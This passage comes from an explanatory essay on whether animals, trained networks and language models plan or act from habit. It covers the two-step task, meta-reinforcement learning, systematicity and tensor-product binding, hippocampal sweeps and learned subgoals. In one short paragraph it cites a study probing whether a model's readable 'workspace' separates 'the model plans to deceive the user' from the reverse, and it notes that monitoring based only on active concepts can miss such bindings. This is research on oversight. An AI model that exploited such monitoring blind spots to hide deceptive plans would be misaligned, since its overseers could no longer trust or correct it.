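$M(s,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to $s'$ starting from $s$, with later visits counting for less. $R(s')$ is the reward in $s'$. A system can learn $M$ by the same temporal-difference method it would use for values, except that the prediction error is about visits instead of reward. To choose, it multiplies the expected number of visits to each state by the current reward there and adds up the results, without simulating anything step by step.

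This is enough for latent learning, because a rat can learn $M$ by wandering and needs only one meal to fill in $R$. It also passes the devaluation test. If the sugar spoils, its entry in $R$ changes, and so does the value of everything that leads to sugar. In the two-step task it can make the same choices as a model-based learner, because the transition probabilities never change. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes simulations of the task in which the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, makes this kind of prediction and the striatum stores values.

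The successor representation fails when the route changes. Suppose a rat has learned that a left turn leads through room 1 to a box of food, and a right turn leads through room 2 to an empty box. The experimenter swaps the doors so that room 1 leads to the empty box and room 2 to the food, then places the rat directly in each room to learn this. Back at the start, a model-based rat can combine what it already knew, that left leads to room 1, with what it just learned, that room 1 leads to the empty box, so it goes right. A rat with a successor representation still has a stored expectation that left leads to the food, and has to go left again to correct it.

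Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran a version of this comparison with people in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Participants adjusted to changes in both reward and route, but they adjusted better to changes in reward. Neither a pure successor representation nor a pure model-based learner predicts this pattern, so the participants probably combined the two methods.

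A system with only a successor representation stores some information about outcomes, but it has no plan in the sense of a sequence of future actions, because $M$ adds up visits without keeping the steps that connect them.

### Habits that imitate planning

The successor representation still contains predictions about what follows, but Akam and colleagues showed that a learner can produce the model-based pattern in the two-step task without predicting the result of either first choice. They mostly used a simplified version suited to animals, in which common transitions happen 80% of the time and each second screen offers only one action. One second screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every so often.

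A "reward-as-cue" learner uses the last trial as a signal for the next one. It learns four habits: after a win on pink, choose A; after a loss on pink, choose B; after a win on blue, choose B; after a loss on blue, choose A. These habits are ordinary stored values, but the situation they belong to includes where the last trial ended and whether it was rewarded. If the learner chooses A, lands on blue by a rare transition and wins, it next chooses B, as a model-based learner would, but without using any knowledge of where B leads.

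The four habits also work well. The result of the last trial indicates the better first choice 80% of the time, whichever screen the learner landed on. The better choice wins on 68% of trials and the worse one on 32%, so a learner with these habits should win about 61% of the time, or slightly less because the screens sometimes swap. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary model-free learner won 59.4% of the time and the model-based one 64.9%.

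A "latent-state" learner does better still. It estimates the probability that pink is currently the better screen, updates the estimate by Bayes' rule after each result, and chooses A when the estimate is high and B when it is low. It earns about as much as the model-based learner, and its choices look very similar. It represents which screen is better, something it can't see directly, but it uses a fixed habit to turn that estimate into an action.

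Experimenters can distinguish the reward-as-cue learner from a model-based learner because it responds only to the last trial, whereas the model-based learner's choices also reflect earlier trials. Comparing how well each model predicts a long series of choices can usually distinguish the latent-state learner too. A more direct solution is to change the task. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version for mice in which the common and rare transitions sometimes swap. A rule like "after a win on pink, choose A" then becomes unreliable, but a learner that tracks where A leads can adapt.

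Even plain model-free learning can look model-based in the simplified task. When such a learner strongly prefers the better choice, it tends to make that choice, so it often wins after a common transition. Trials with this outcome therefore tend to start with a stronger preference than other trials, and the learner is more likely to repeat its choice after them, even though it ignores the transition. Akam and colleagues removed this effect by including in the analysis whether each choice was the better one. They found it negligible in the original human task.

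In the original task, however, planning hardly improves performance. Akam and colleagues' simulated model-free learner won 55.8% of the time and the model-based one 55.7%, and *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds no advantage in accuracy from planning. People may plan in this task because the experimenters explain its structure beforehand, which they can't do for a rat.

This also matters for claims about language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the two-step task as text and concluded from its choices that it used a "deliberate model-based approach". Those choices alone don't justify that conclusion, for the reasons Akam and colleagues gave in 2015. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a study of the language model Centaur, states that any agent performing the task must evaluate its first choice using an internal representation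 of the transitions. That claim seems too strong, because the latent-state learner does as well as the model-based one.

### A model-free rule that trains a different learner

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, trained a recurrent neural network on the two-step task. This kind of network has a memory because its activations carry over from one moment to the next. At each step, the network received what was on the screen, its last action and the last reward. Over many episodes, a model-free rule adjusted its weights to earn more reward. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network.

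With its weights frozen, the network could no longer learn through the training rule, but it still adapted to wins and losses during the test through changes in its activations. Training had produced a second learning process inside the network, which is why this approach is called meta-reinforcement learning. In another of the researchers' simulations, the training rule had a learning rate of 0.00005, while the learning rates they inferred from the network's choices were thousands of times larger.

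On the two-step task, all eight networks that Wang and colleagues trained showed the model-based pattern, switching after a win that followed a rare transition. They also compared one network's prediction errors with those of the two standard learners. The model-based learner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors, while the model-free learner's errors accounted for almost none.

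*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper from the same research programme, gives another example of such a network doing much more than repeating rewarded choices. The network had five choices per episode among eleven levers. Nine levers gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5, with the position of the good lever changing every episode. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the amount showed which lever was the good one. The network learned to pull this lever first and then use the good one for the remaining pulls. This earns about 20.5 per episode on average, compared with 11 for trying the other ten levers at random until the good one turns up. The first pull gives up immediate reward, but the network makes it because training rewarded whole episodes that began with the informative lever.

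The training rule therefore doesn't limit a network to storing a value for each action. This is strong evidence against inferring that a system contains only habits because it learned only from reward. The network's memory and the changing task both mattered. With a single fixed task, a stored preference would have been enough, and training would not have favored anything else.

It is unclear whether the second learner is model-based. *Learning to reinforcement learn* acknowledged that Akam and colleagues' alternatives could explain its choices. Wang and colleagues later looked several trials back and found that earlier trials also affected its choices, which rules out the reward-as-cue habit but not the latent-state strategy.

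Two later studies suggest that such networks learn the latent-state strategy. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained networks on the task and found that the model-based and latent-state families both fitted the networks' behaviour well. But only the latent-state model matched their choice probabilities from trial to trial, and the match improved with more training. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, plotted how much a network's preference changed after each result against how strong the preference already was. The plot resembled that of a learner using Bayesian inference to estimate which screen was better, not that of a model-based reinforcement learner. It deviated slightly from the Bayesian pattern because the network's memory of earlier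 trials slightly distorted its estimate.

On current evidence, these networks seem to infer a hidden fact about the world from recent results and have a learned response to it. This involves more than a stored value, but it doesn't require working out what each action would lead to. A different task might produce something closer to planning, and Jensen and colleagues later trained a network that can simulate a route before it moves.

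Real animals fit neither textbook description well. Ji-An and colleagues fitted very small networks to the choices of rats and mice in the same kind of task. After a rare transition led to a reward, the animals became roughly indifferent between the two first choices, whereas a model-free learner should have repeated its choice and a model-based one should have switched. None of the standard models they tested predicted this, even though the animals' average choices can look model-based.

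### Looking for the prediction itself

A better way to settle the question is to look for the predicted outcomes inside the system. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried this with people in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*. Each participant learned two separate environments with two routes in each. A route was a sequence of three pictures ending in a reward that changed over time. Trials in each environment could begin from either of two starting points, both leading to the same two routes. Participants could benefit from the last reward by repeating a rewarded choice if the trial began from the same starting point as last time, but they had to use their knowledge of the routes if it began from the other one.

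The researchers trained classifiers to recognise each picture from magnetic signals measured outside the head. Before participants chose, these classifiers detected the pictures along the available routes in the right order, about 70 milliseconds apart. The sequences were stronger when the starting point had changed, which is when planning would help. This effect did not appear for routes in the other environment, which the participant couldn't reach on that trial.

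This is better evidence of looking ahead than choices alone, because someone relying on a latent-state habit would have no reason to run through the pictures on each route. It is still correlational, because the researchers didn't disrupt the sequences to see whether the choices got worse. The experiment shows that the information was present at the right time, but not that the participants used it.

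## The argument that associations cannot carry structured thoughts

A link from pressing a lever to getting sugar only has to record that the first leads to the second. Many plans and goals also depend on who does what. "Ann wants Bob to move the box" and "Bob wants Ann to move the box" describe different goals, but both contain Ann, Bob, wanting, moving and the box. If each of these ideas only brings the others to mind, nothing distinguishes the two thoughts. To represent Ann's goal, a system also has to record roles (who wants, who moves) and bind each role to its filler, the person or thing that occupies it.

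The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of predication and traces it to Kant. Suppose someone's idea of birds brings up the idea of flying. This person has one idea and then another, but may never have thought that birds fly. A stronger link wouldn't help, because it would only make the second idea follow more reliably.

### The argument from systematicity

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, turned this problem into an argument against connectionism, the view that the mind works as a neural network. It goes roughly as follows:

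1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part means the same thing in both.
3. The states of a connectionist network don't have parts in this sense. They only activate or inhibit one another.
4. So the mind is not a connectionist network, at least at the level where it represents the world.

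To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a speaker of English with someone who has memorised a huge phrase book. The second person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. They expect the same of animals, so an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn the reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite no experiment for this and say only that they are "prepared to bet" on it, which seems reasonable.

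Two simple machines illustrate their third premise. One is a network in which a unit labelled "A and B" excites a unit labelled "A". It can infer A from A and B, but it needs a separate link to infer C from C and D. The other writes out expressions, and its expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, so a single rule, "from P and Q, write P", covers every case. The network's label has parts too, but the unit doesn't, and the network would run the same way with different labels.

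One fix is to give the network separate units for John as agent (the one who acts) and John as patient (the one acted on). This distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same six units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific units, such as one for John as the lover of Mary, would solve this, but the network would then need about as many units as there are sentences. Separate units also don't explain why anyone who has the unit for John as agent should have the one for John as patient.

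Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could have structured states, since someone could build one that runs a symbol-processing program. *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma for connectionism. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind. If it does explain systematicity, but by implementing a language of thought (a system of mental symbols with its own grammar), it isn't an alternative to the language of thought theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn also reject a compromise in which thoughts have structure but follow one another by association. They argue that association "is not a structure sensitive relation" and so can't explain why one thought follows sensibly from another.

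### Binding by multiplication

Paul Smolensky proposed a way for networks to represent structure in 1990. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper that Smolensky co-wrote, describe the method. Each filler $f_i$ and each role $r_i$ is a vector, or list of numbers. The network multiplies each filler by its role and adds up the results:

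$$T=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid.

For example, let Ann be $(2,1)$, Bob $(1,3)$, the role of wanter $(1,1)$ and the role of mover $(1,-1)$. Leaving out the box, "Ann wants Bob to move it" becomes

$$\text{Ann}\otimes\text{wanter}+\text{Bob}\otimes\text{mover}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

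"Bob wants Ann to move it" becomes a different grid:

$$\text{Bob}\otimes\text{wanter}+\text{Ann}\otimes\text{mover}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding Ann and Bob without their roles would give $(3,4)$ in both cases.

To find out who wants something, the network multiplies the first grid by the wanter vector and divides by that vector's squared length, which is 2:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\text{Ann}$$

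The same calculation with the mover vector gives $(1,3)$, which is Bob. This works because the two role vectors are at right angles. If they weren't, the answer for the other role would contain some of Bob's vector.

A network that can represent one of these thoughts in this way has everything required to represent the other. If the only roles are agent and patient, the problem with two clauses returns, because John and Bill are both agents and the sums are the same. The solution is to build roles by multiplication too, so that "agent of the first clause" combines "agent" with "first clause". This also works for one goal inside another, but the grid grows with each level.

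It is debatable whether such a grid has parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn require a symbol's parts to be physically present and to cause what the system does, but every number in the first grid mixes Ann with Bob. *On being systematically connectionist* found in 1994 that it was generally unclear whether this and similar models met the challenge. To represent a goal, it seems enough that the rest of the network can recover who wants what and act on it. But Smolensky's proposal shows only that someone could design such a network, not that training would produce one.

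### Training a network to be systematic

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested people and networks on the same invented language. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Other words operate on the words around them. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. After seeing 14 examples, the 25 participants interpreted 10 new instructions and got them exactly right 80.7% of the time.

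The network was a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 short tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules. The meaning of "dax" changed from task to task, so memorising it was no use. The network had to work out the meanings from the examples and then combine them. As in the meta-reinforcement-learning experiments, the researchers froze the weights before the test.

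The best of ten trained networks got every answer right when it gave its most probable response. When Lake and Baroni sampled its responses instead, it scored 82.4%, very close to the human result. The perfect score is better evidence of systematicity than this match, because they had deliberately included human-like mistakes in the training at about the rate people make them.

The clearest evidence comes from two standard benchmarks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. One of its tests provides a single example of "jump" and then asks for combinations such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". COGS asks for the logical form of English sentences. Lake and Baroni compared their method with ordinary training of the same kind of network. The error rates were:

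| Test | Ordinary training | Lake and Baroni's training |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new words and combinations | 6.08% | 0.87% |

Lake and Baroni's network became systematic through practice at combining words whose meanings kept changing. They added no symbolic machinery and did not specify the network's internal representations. So networks can learn to be systematic, though they aren't automatically.

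### How language models bind roles

Language models don't usually receive this special training, but there is now good evidence that they bind fillers to roles. McCoy and colleagues tested seven of them. They built a separate model that had to represent its input as tensor products, and trained it to match a language model's internal vectors. When they put its vectors into the language model in place of the originals, the language model's behaviour remained largely unchanged.

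They also edited a single role. After the model read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's, and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is stronger evidence than a successful probe would be.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the language model just has a separate feature for every word in every role, which is the fix that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. They left certain combinations out of the training data for their tensor-product model. Although that data never included "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, the tensor-product model still correctly predicted how the language model would represent the word in that role. This would be surprising if "scientist as subject" were an unrelated feature.

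Other experiments show how models look up a bound item. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to answer what Tim loves. The researchers ran the model on a second list, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and asked what Ann loved. They then copied the activations from the end of this second prompt into the first run. There were three possible results:

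- "Jam", if the activations meant "whatever is in second place".
- "Ale", if they meant "whatever goes with Ann".
- "Pie", if they pointed directly to the word "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that nine models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, used a mixture of all three mechanisms. Position dominated at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of lists of 20 groups with three items each, position explained only about 20% of one small model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring positions. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the probabilities of that model's answers with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, which was worse than treating all the answers as equally likely.

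These models don't work exactly like a symbol system, because they sometimes return the tenth item in a list when looking up the ninth, which an ordinary computer program doesn't do. Their lookup by name is closer to association, but they link Ann with ale while reading one sentence rather than through repeated pairings.

*Attention as Binding* (2025) offers one account of how transformers might do this. A transformer's attention compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector for each earlier word, then adds up the words' "value" vectors, giving more weight to words whose keys match the query more closely. If keys encode roles and values encode fillers, attention can recover a filler from its role. This works best when the keys are nearly at right angles, as in the example with Ann and Bob. Overlapping keys would mix up neighbouring items, which could explain the errors in the middle of long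 lists.

Role bindings are easier to detect in some parts of a model than in others. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the workspace, a small part of the activations that researchers can translate into words, distinguishes "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model". The tests used simpler sentences with varied word order and grammar. Linear probes identified who did what almost perfectly from the full activations of three models, but they did worse from the workspace than from a random part of the activations of the same size. Someone who reads only a list of active concepts could therefore conclude that a model has no role bindings when they are present elsewhere in its activations.

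### The case for a language of thought

The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2023 that a language-like format still best explains much of thought. By this they mean a format with a group of properties that tend to occur together, including separate parts, roles independent of their fillers, and logical operators such as "not" and "or". They think this format appears in perception and in the minds of infants and animals, as well as in deliberate reasoning.

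Research on implicit attitudes, which psychologists measure indirectly and usually treat as associations, supports this view. If these attitudes were only associations, only further pairings should change them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia describes an experiment in which people read about a man who broke into a building and seemed to ransack it. Their implicit attitude to him changed as soon as they learned that he was rescuing people from a fire. In other studies, reading a single statement about someone created a stronger attitude than repeated pairings did. Both results are hard to explain if the mind stores only how often things have occurred together.

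One reply is that thought is less systematic than this view assumes. The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Andy Clark wrote that "concepts do not compose most of the time". Lake and Baroni's participants did make mistakes, and about a quarter of these came from treating each word as standing for exactly one circle. But the participants usually interpreted instructions they had never seen correctly, and their mistakes don't explain how.

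In another reply, Robert Rescorla argued that conditioning can produce more than links between two single stimuli. In his experiments, animals learned to treat a compound of two stimuli as a unit and to associate that unit with something else. This doesn't solve the problem of roles, because a unit for Ann and Bob together doesn't specify which of them wants the box moved.

The best reply is that thought does have a language-like format, but that this isn't evidence against minds being networks. If training can produce roles and fillers in a network, then minds could use them and still be networks. McCoy and colleagues take this view, and see their results as evidence that structure matters for intelligence, since networks learn it even when nobody builds it in.

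### Which premise fails

The argument works against systems that contain only links or stored values. Lind's simulated apes, for example, have nowhere to record that Ann is the one who wants and Bob the one who moves. But the premise that network states never have parts is wrong, unless "part" means something physically separate. A network can use tensor products to combine roles and fillers, and the experiments on language models show that ordinary training can produce something very similar.

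Neither networks nor symbol systems have to be systematic. The SCAN results show this for networks, and a programmer could write symbolic rules that allow "John" before "loves" but not after it. Fodor and Pylyshyn could object that connectionism therefore doesn't explain why thought is always systematic, but the same objection applies to symbol systems. Both need a further explanation of why the system treats the two positions alike, and for a network this can be its training.

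The dilemma also matters less here than it did in 1988. Its second half is that a structured network merely implements a symbol system, which would count against connectionism as a rival theory of the mind. But if learning by association can produce such a network, an associative learner can represent plans and goals with roles, although it has then learned more than a set of associations.

A related argument from the same paper has held up better. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that thought is productive, meaning that people can in principle form thoughts of any length. A symbol-processing machine can handle longer expressions if it gets more memory, with no change to its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the network itself. Lake and Baroni's network did well on somewhat longer answers in the invented language, getting 77.8% correct compared with 72.5% for people. But on the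 parts of SCAN and COGS that required longer outputs or new, more complex sentence structures, it got every answer wrong. A network could bind every role correctly in short plans and still fail on plans much longer than those it was trained on.

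## Representing options before acting on them

A system that can bind roles to fillers can represent "I walk to the shop" as well as "the neighbour walks to the shop". To treat the first as an option, it must also be able to represent the act without carrying it out, connect it with what it would lead to, and compare it with alternatives. The baker without eggs, for example, considers going to the shop or asking the neighbour while standing in her kitchen. She connects the shop with a twenty-minute walk and the neighbour with a possible refusal, and can compare these before doing either.

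An animal can have several response tendencies without representing them as options. A cat that meets a dog may be ready both to fight and to run. The stronger tendency determines what it does, and the cat doesn't need to represent the result of either response.

### Reactive and deliberative systems

The philosopher Aaron Sloman, who studied which designs could produce minds, contrasted reactive architectures with deliberative ones. A reactive system goes straight from its current state and input to a response, without first considering what might happen. It can still be complicated, with memory, learning and many responses active at once. A deliberative system can represent actions it hasn't taken, work out what would happen if it took them, and choose between them.

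*Deliberative Architectures* (Logan, 2004), a university lecture on designing AI agents, defines deliberation as "the explicit consideration of alternative courses of action". The agent generates alternative means or ends and chooses one. For example, a baker can deliberate about how to get eggs or whether to bake at all.

Logan adds that some of the agent's internal states must be counterfactual, meaning they refer to hypothetical situations or to actions not yet taken. These states must also influence what the agent chooses, which excludes a system that represents possible futures but then acts from habit. To represent hypothetical situations, the agent needs representations whose parts it can recombine, the kind of structure Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks lacked.

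Logan's example is Shakey (1966–1972), the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. Before moving, Shakey used a symbolic description of its surroundings to work out which actions would achieve a goal, such as pushing an object from one place to another. Shakey clearly represented options, but its designers had programmed it to do so, and it operated in a simplified environment where nothing moved unless Shakey moved it. A network that learns by association has to acquire such representations from experience, if it acquires them at all.

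### What a list of action scores leaves out

Many game-playing networks produce one number for each available action and usually take the action with the highest number. Suppose such a network controls a robot in a corridor with two doors, and gives both doors a score of 5. The left room always contains £5. The right room contains £10 half the time and nothing the other half. Both scores are correct as averages, but if the robot needs £8 for a train ticket, only the right door can help, and the network can't tell this from two equal scores.

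The list does have two features of a set of options, since the robot can score a door without opening it and can compare the scores. But the scores aren't tied to what is behind the doors, so the robot can compare the doors only by how much reward each has produced. If such a list were enough to represent options, every network that chooses between actions would represent them, even an untrained one with random weights.

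De Wit and Dickinson's model of the lever-pressing rat comes closer, because it ties the idea of pressing to the sugar that pressing produces.

The list at a network's output also doesn't show how the network produced it. An earlier layer might represent both rooms and their contents, with only the final scores reaching the output. Similarly, a rat's behaviour at a fork shows which way it went, but not whether it considered the other way first.

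### Rats at a choice point

A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. By recording many of them at once, researchers can estimate the rat's location from the firing alone. If the cells for the left arm of a maze fire while the rat is still at the fork, they represent a place other than the rat's current location.

In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported this kind of activity in CA3, a region of the hippocampus, in rats running through mazes with T-shaped choice points. As a rat made its decision, the location decoded from its CA3 cells swept ahead of it, first down one path and then down the other. The sweeps went ahead of the rat more than behind it, which suggests that they weren't just traces of where it had been. They also occurred at other important moments, such as when a rat was recovering from an error. MindBlog's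 *Observing rat brains as they look to the future* (2007) describes an example in which a rat looks in one direction and the cells for that position fire over about half a second.

Animals in the wild often have to choose faster than this, for example while escaping from a predator. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) looked for representations of alternatives in rats that were still running. They analysed 1,756 cells from 12 rats that had to alternate between the left and right arms of a W-shaped maze, with no cue indicating which came next.

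While a rat moves, its hippocampus has a rhythm of about eight cycles per second, called theta. Kay and colleagues found that as the rats ran towards the fork, cells for the left arm could fire on one cycle and cells for the right arm on the next, with each cycle lasting about 125 milliseconds. Activity for either arm came mostly in the second half of a cycle, while activity in the first half tended to represent the rat's current position.

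Some alternation would occur by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each cycle represented left or right, four cycles in a row would alternate one time in eight. Kay and colleagues used all the recorded cells together to decode which arm each cycle represented, and looked for alternation lasting at least four cycles. They shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times, which keeps the number of cycles for each arm but destroys any pattern in the sequence. The real data contained more alternation than almost all the shuffled versions ($p=0.0034$). They also compared each period of alternation with shuffled data from the same recording session. Of 141 periods, 93 passed a 5% significance test, compared with about 7 expected by chance.

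The pattern was also linked to choosing. Individual cells were more likely to skip every other cycle when a rat was approaching the fork than when it was coming back. The alternation often occurred while the rat was moving fast and not making the side-to-side head movements that researchers usually treat as a sign of deliberation.

This is good evidence that rats represent places they could go before they go there. The rats represented one arm at a time, unlike a language model that holds several candidate rhyme words at once. The evidence that the rats used these representations to choose is weaker, because the decoded activity didn't reliably predict which arm a rat would take. This could be because the rats were deliberating and considered both arms equally, or because the activity has no effect on the choice. Kay and colleagues couldn't separate these possibilities because they recorded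 the alternation without disrupting it. Their decoding also shows places but not what the rat expected to find there.

Another difficulty is that the wrong arm in an alternation task is usually the one the rat visited last, so activity representing that arm could equally reflect a memory or a possible future. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a review by some of the same researchers, notes that others have interpreted such firing as representing past or expected experience, but argues that some findings fit possibilities in general better. Another review, *Thinking about possibilities*, interprets the results as showing "at least basic dual representations of alternative possibilities". That description seems fair if "dual" means that the possibilities are represented one after the other.

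### Actions that last many steps

A rat's choice of the left arm of a maze is one decision, but carrying it out takes many movements. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the learner makes a new decision at every time step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the mathematics to courses of action that last more than one step. They called these "options", but "extended actions" is a clearer name, because a learner can have one without representing it in advance.

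An extended action is a triple $(I,\pi,\beta)$:

- $I$, the initiation set, contains the situations in which the action can start.
- $\pi$, the policy, gives the probability of each one-step action while the extended action is running.
- $\beta$, the stopping condition, gives the probability that the extended action ends in each situation.

For opening a door, $I$ contains every situation with a closed door within reach. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The stopping probability $\beta$ is 0 while the door is closed and 1 once it is open. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step. If $\beta$ is 0.1 everywhere, an option lasts ten steps on average.

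A learner can store a value for the whole routine. If extended action $o$ starts in situation $s$ and ends $k$ steps later in $s'$, the temporal-difference rule becomes

$$Q(s,o)\leftarrow Q(s,o)+\alpha\Big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_k+\gamma^kV(s')-Q(s,o)\Big]$$

$Q(s,o)$ is the stored value of starting $o$ in $s$, and $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the rewards along the way. Storing values for whole routines speeds up learning because value can move back $k$ steps at once. If two five-step routines cover a chain of ten behaviours, the first routine starts to gain value on the second trial, rather than on the tenth as in Lind's model.

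Under this definition, a learner can start a routine without considering it first. Brushing one's teeth on seeing the toothbrush, for example, has a start, a policy and an end, but can be pure habit. An extended action is an option in the baker's sense only if the system can represent the action and what it leads to while doing something else.

### Why reward alone often fails to produce them

Designers can write extended actions by hand, but it would be better if a system could discover them. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* that attempts to learn them from reward often end in degenerate routines. This happens because one-step actions can achieve anything a long routine can, so reward alone doesn't favour long routines. Stopping early lets the learner reconsider without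 losing reward, and the routines may shrink to single steps. Alternatively, one routine may grow until it covers the whole task and the others fall out of use. In both cases the learner ends up with roughly what it would have had without extended actions.

Rare rewards make this worse. If a game gives no points until the player has done hundreds of things correctly, reward can't shape any routines before the first success.

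One solution is to learn the routines from something other than reward. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, describe Wayfarer, a system that learns which features of a game change slowly as it plays. In a building, for example, which room someone is in changes more slowly than their position within the room. For each slow feature $u$, Wayfarer trains one routine to increase it and another to decrease it. The first routine's reward over $n$ steps is

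$$u(x_{t+n})-u(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is what the system observes at time $t$. The routines thus get practice at reaching distant parts of the game before it has scored any points.

On ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty, these routines multiplied the median score relative to human players by 2.51 and the mean by 1.21 after 100 million frames. In *Private Eye*, a single routine reached a gun that otherwise takes about 600 correct decisions in a row. Routines that Wayfarer had learned in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* also worked for climbing ropes and avoiding deadly skulls in rooms it had never entered.

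Even so, Wayfarer is model-free, so what it has is still a list of action scores, though some of the actions last much longer.

### Subgoals in a network that only predicts actions

Kobayashi and colleagues looked for extended actions in networks that had never received a reward. They trained the networks on records that contained only what expert agents saw and did in two small worlds. In one, an expert walked around a seven-by-seven grid with four walls and eight coloured squares, stepping on certain colours in a certain order. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", did a similar task by controlling its eight joints. The networks learned to predict the next action and, in some versions, the next observation.

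The experts' routes in the grid were built from four subgoals, A, B, C and D, each consisting of two colours to visit in sequence. Every training route contained three subgoals, such as A, C, B. The test route contained six: A, B, C, D, A, B. The training routes never went directly from A to B, B to C, C to D or D to A, so every transition between subgoals in the test was new, as was also true of the ant's test.

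Predicting an expert's next step is easier if you know where the expert is going. Linear probes could partly decode the current subgoal from the activations of the six-layer grid network. Their accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. An accuracy of 50% is better than it sounds, because the first few steps of a route can lead to several colours, and even a perfect observer could not tell which one the expert was after. The probes assigned more probability to the right subgoal as the route unfolded. The network had learned to infer something about another agent's goal from its behaviour, although it was never given any goals during training.

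The researchers then tried to make the networks pursue a chosen subgoal. They froze each network's weights and trained a linear controller for each subgoal $g$, a matrix $U_g$ that changes the activations $e$ at one layer:

$$e\leftarrow e+U_g\,e$$

The researchers used the true subgoal labels to train each controller to make the experts' actions more probable whenever its subgoal was current. In the test, they switched on the controllers for A, B, C and so on in the right order. The controlled networks completed the new sequences at a high rate in both worlds.

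The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though probes could still read the subgoal in later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that turning a subgoal into a particular movement takes several layers, which would explain why controllers near the output work less well.

A fixed matrix is too simple to find a way around randomly placed walls, so the network must already have had that skill. Nanda and colleagues edited a single Othello disc using the direction their probe had found. This experiment is less direct because the controllers learned their own changes to the activations. It shows that the network could pursue a subgoal when something selected it, but not that the subgoal information found by the probes normally drives the network's predictions.

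### Discovering the routines and reinforcing them

Labels for subgoals are rarely available outside such experiments. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore added a second network, the metacontroller, to discover the subgoals itself. It produces a short code $z_t$ at each moment, which it translates into a linear controller for the frozen base network. A switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines whether to keep the old code or adopt a newly proposed one, $\tilde z_t$:

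$$z_t=\beta_t\,\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

The same controller stays in place while the switch is near 0, and a new one replaces it when the switch is near 1. The switch therefore acts as a stopping condition, and the base network under a fixed controller acts as a policy.

The metacontroller was trained to improve the base network's predictions of the experts' actions, with a penalty on how much information its proposed codes carried. During training it received each complete record, because an expert's subgoal often becomes clear only later. It learned to switch codes almost exactly when the expert changed subgoals, although it was never given the times of these changes.

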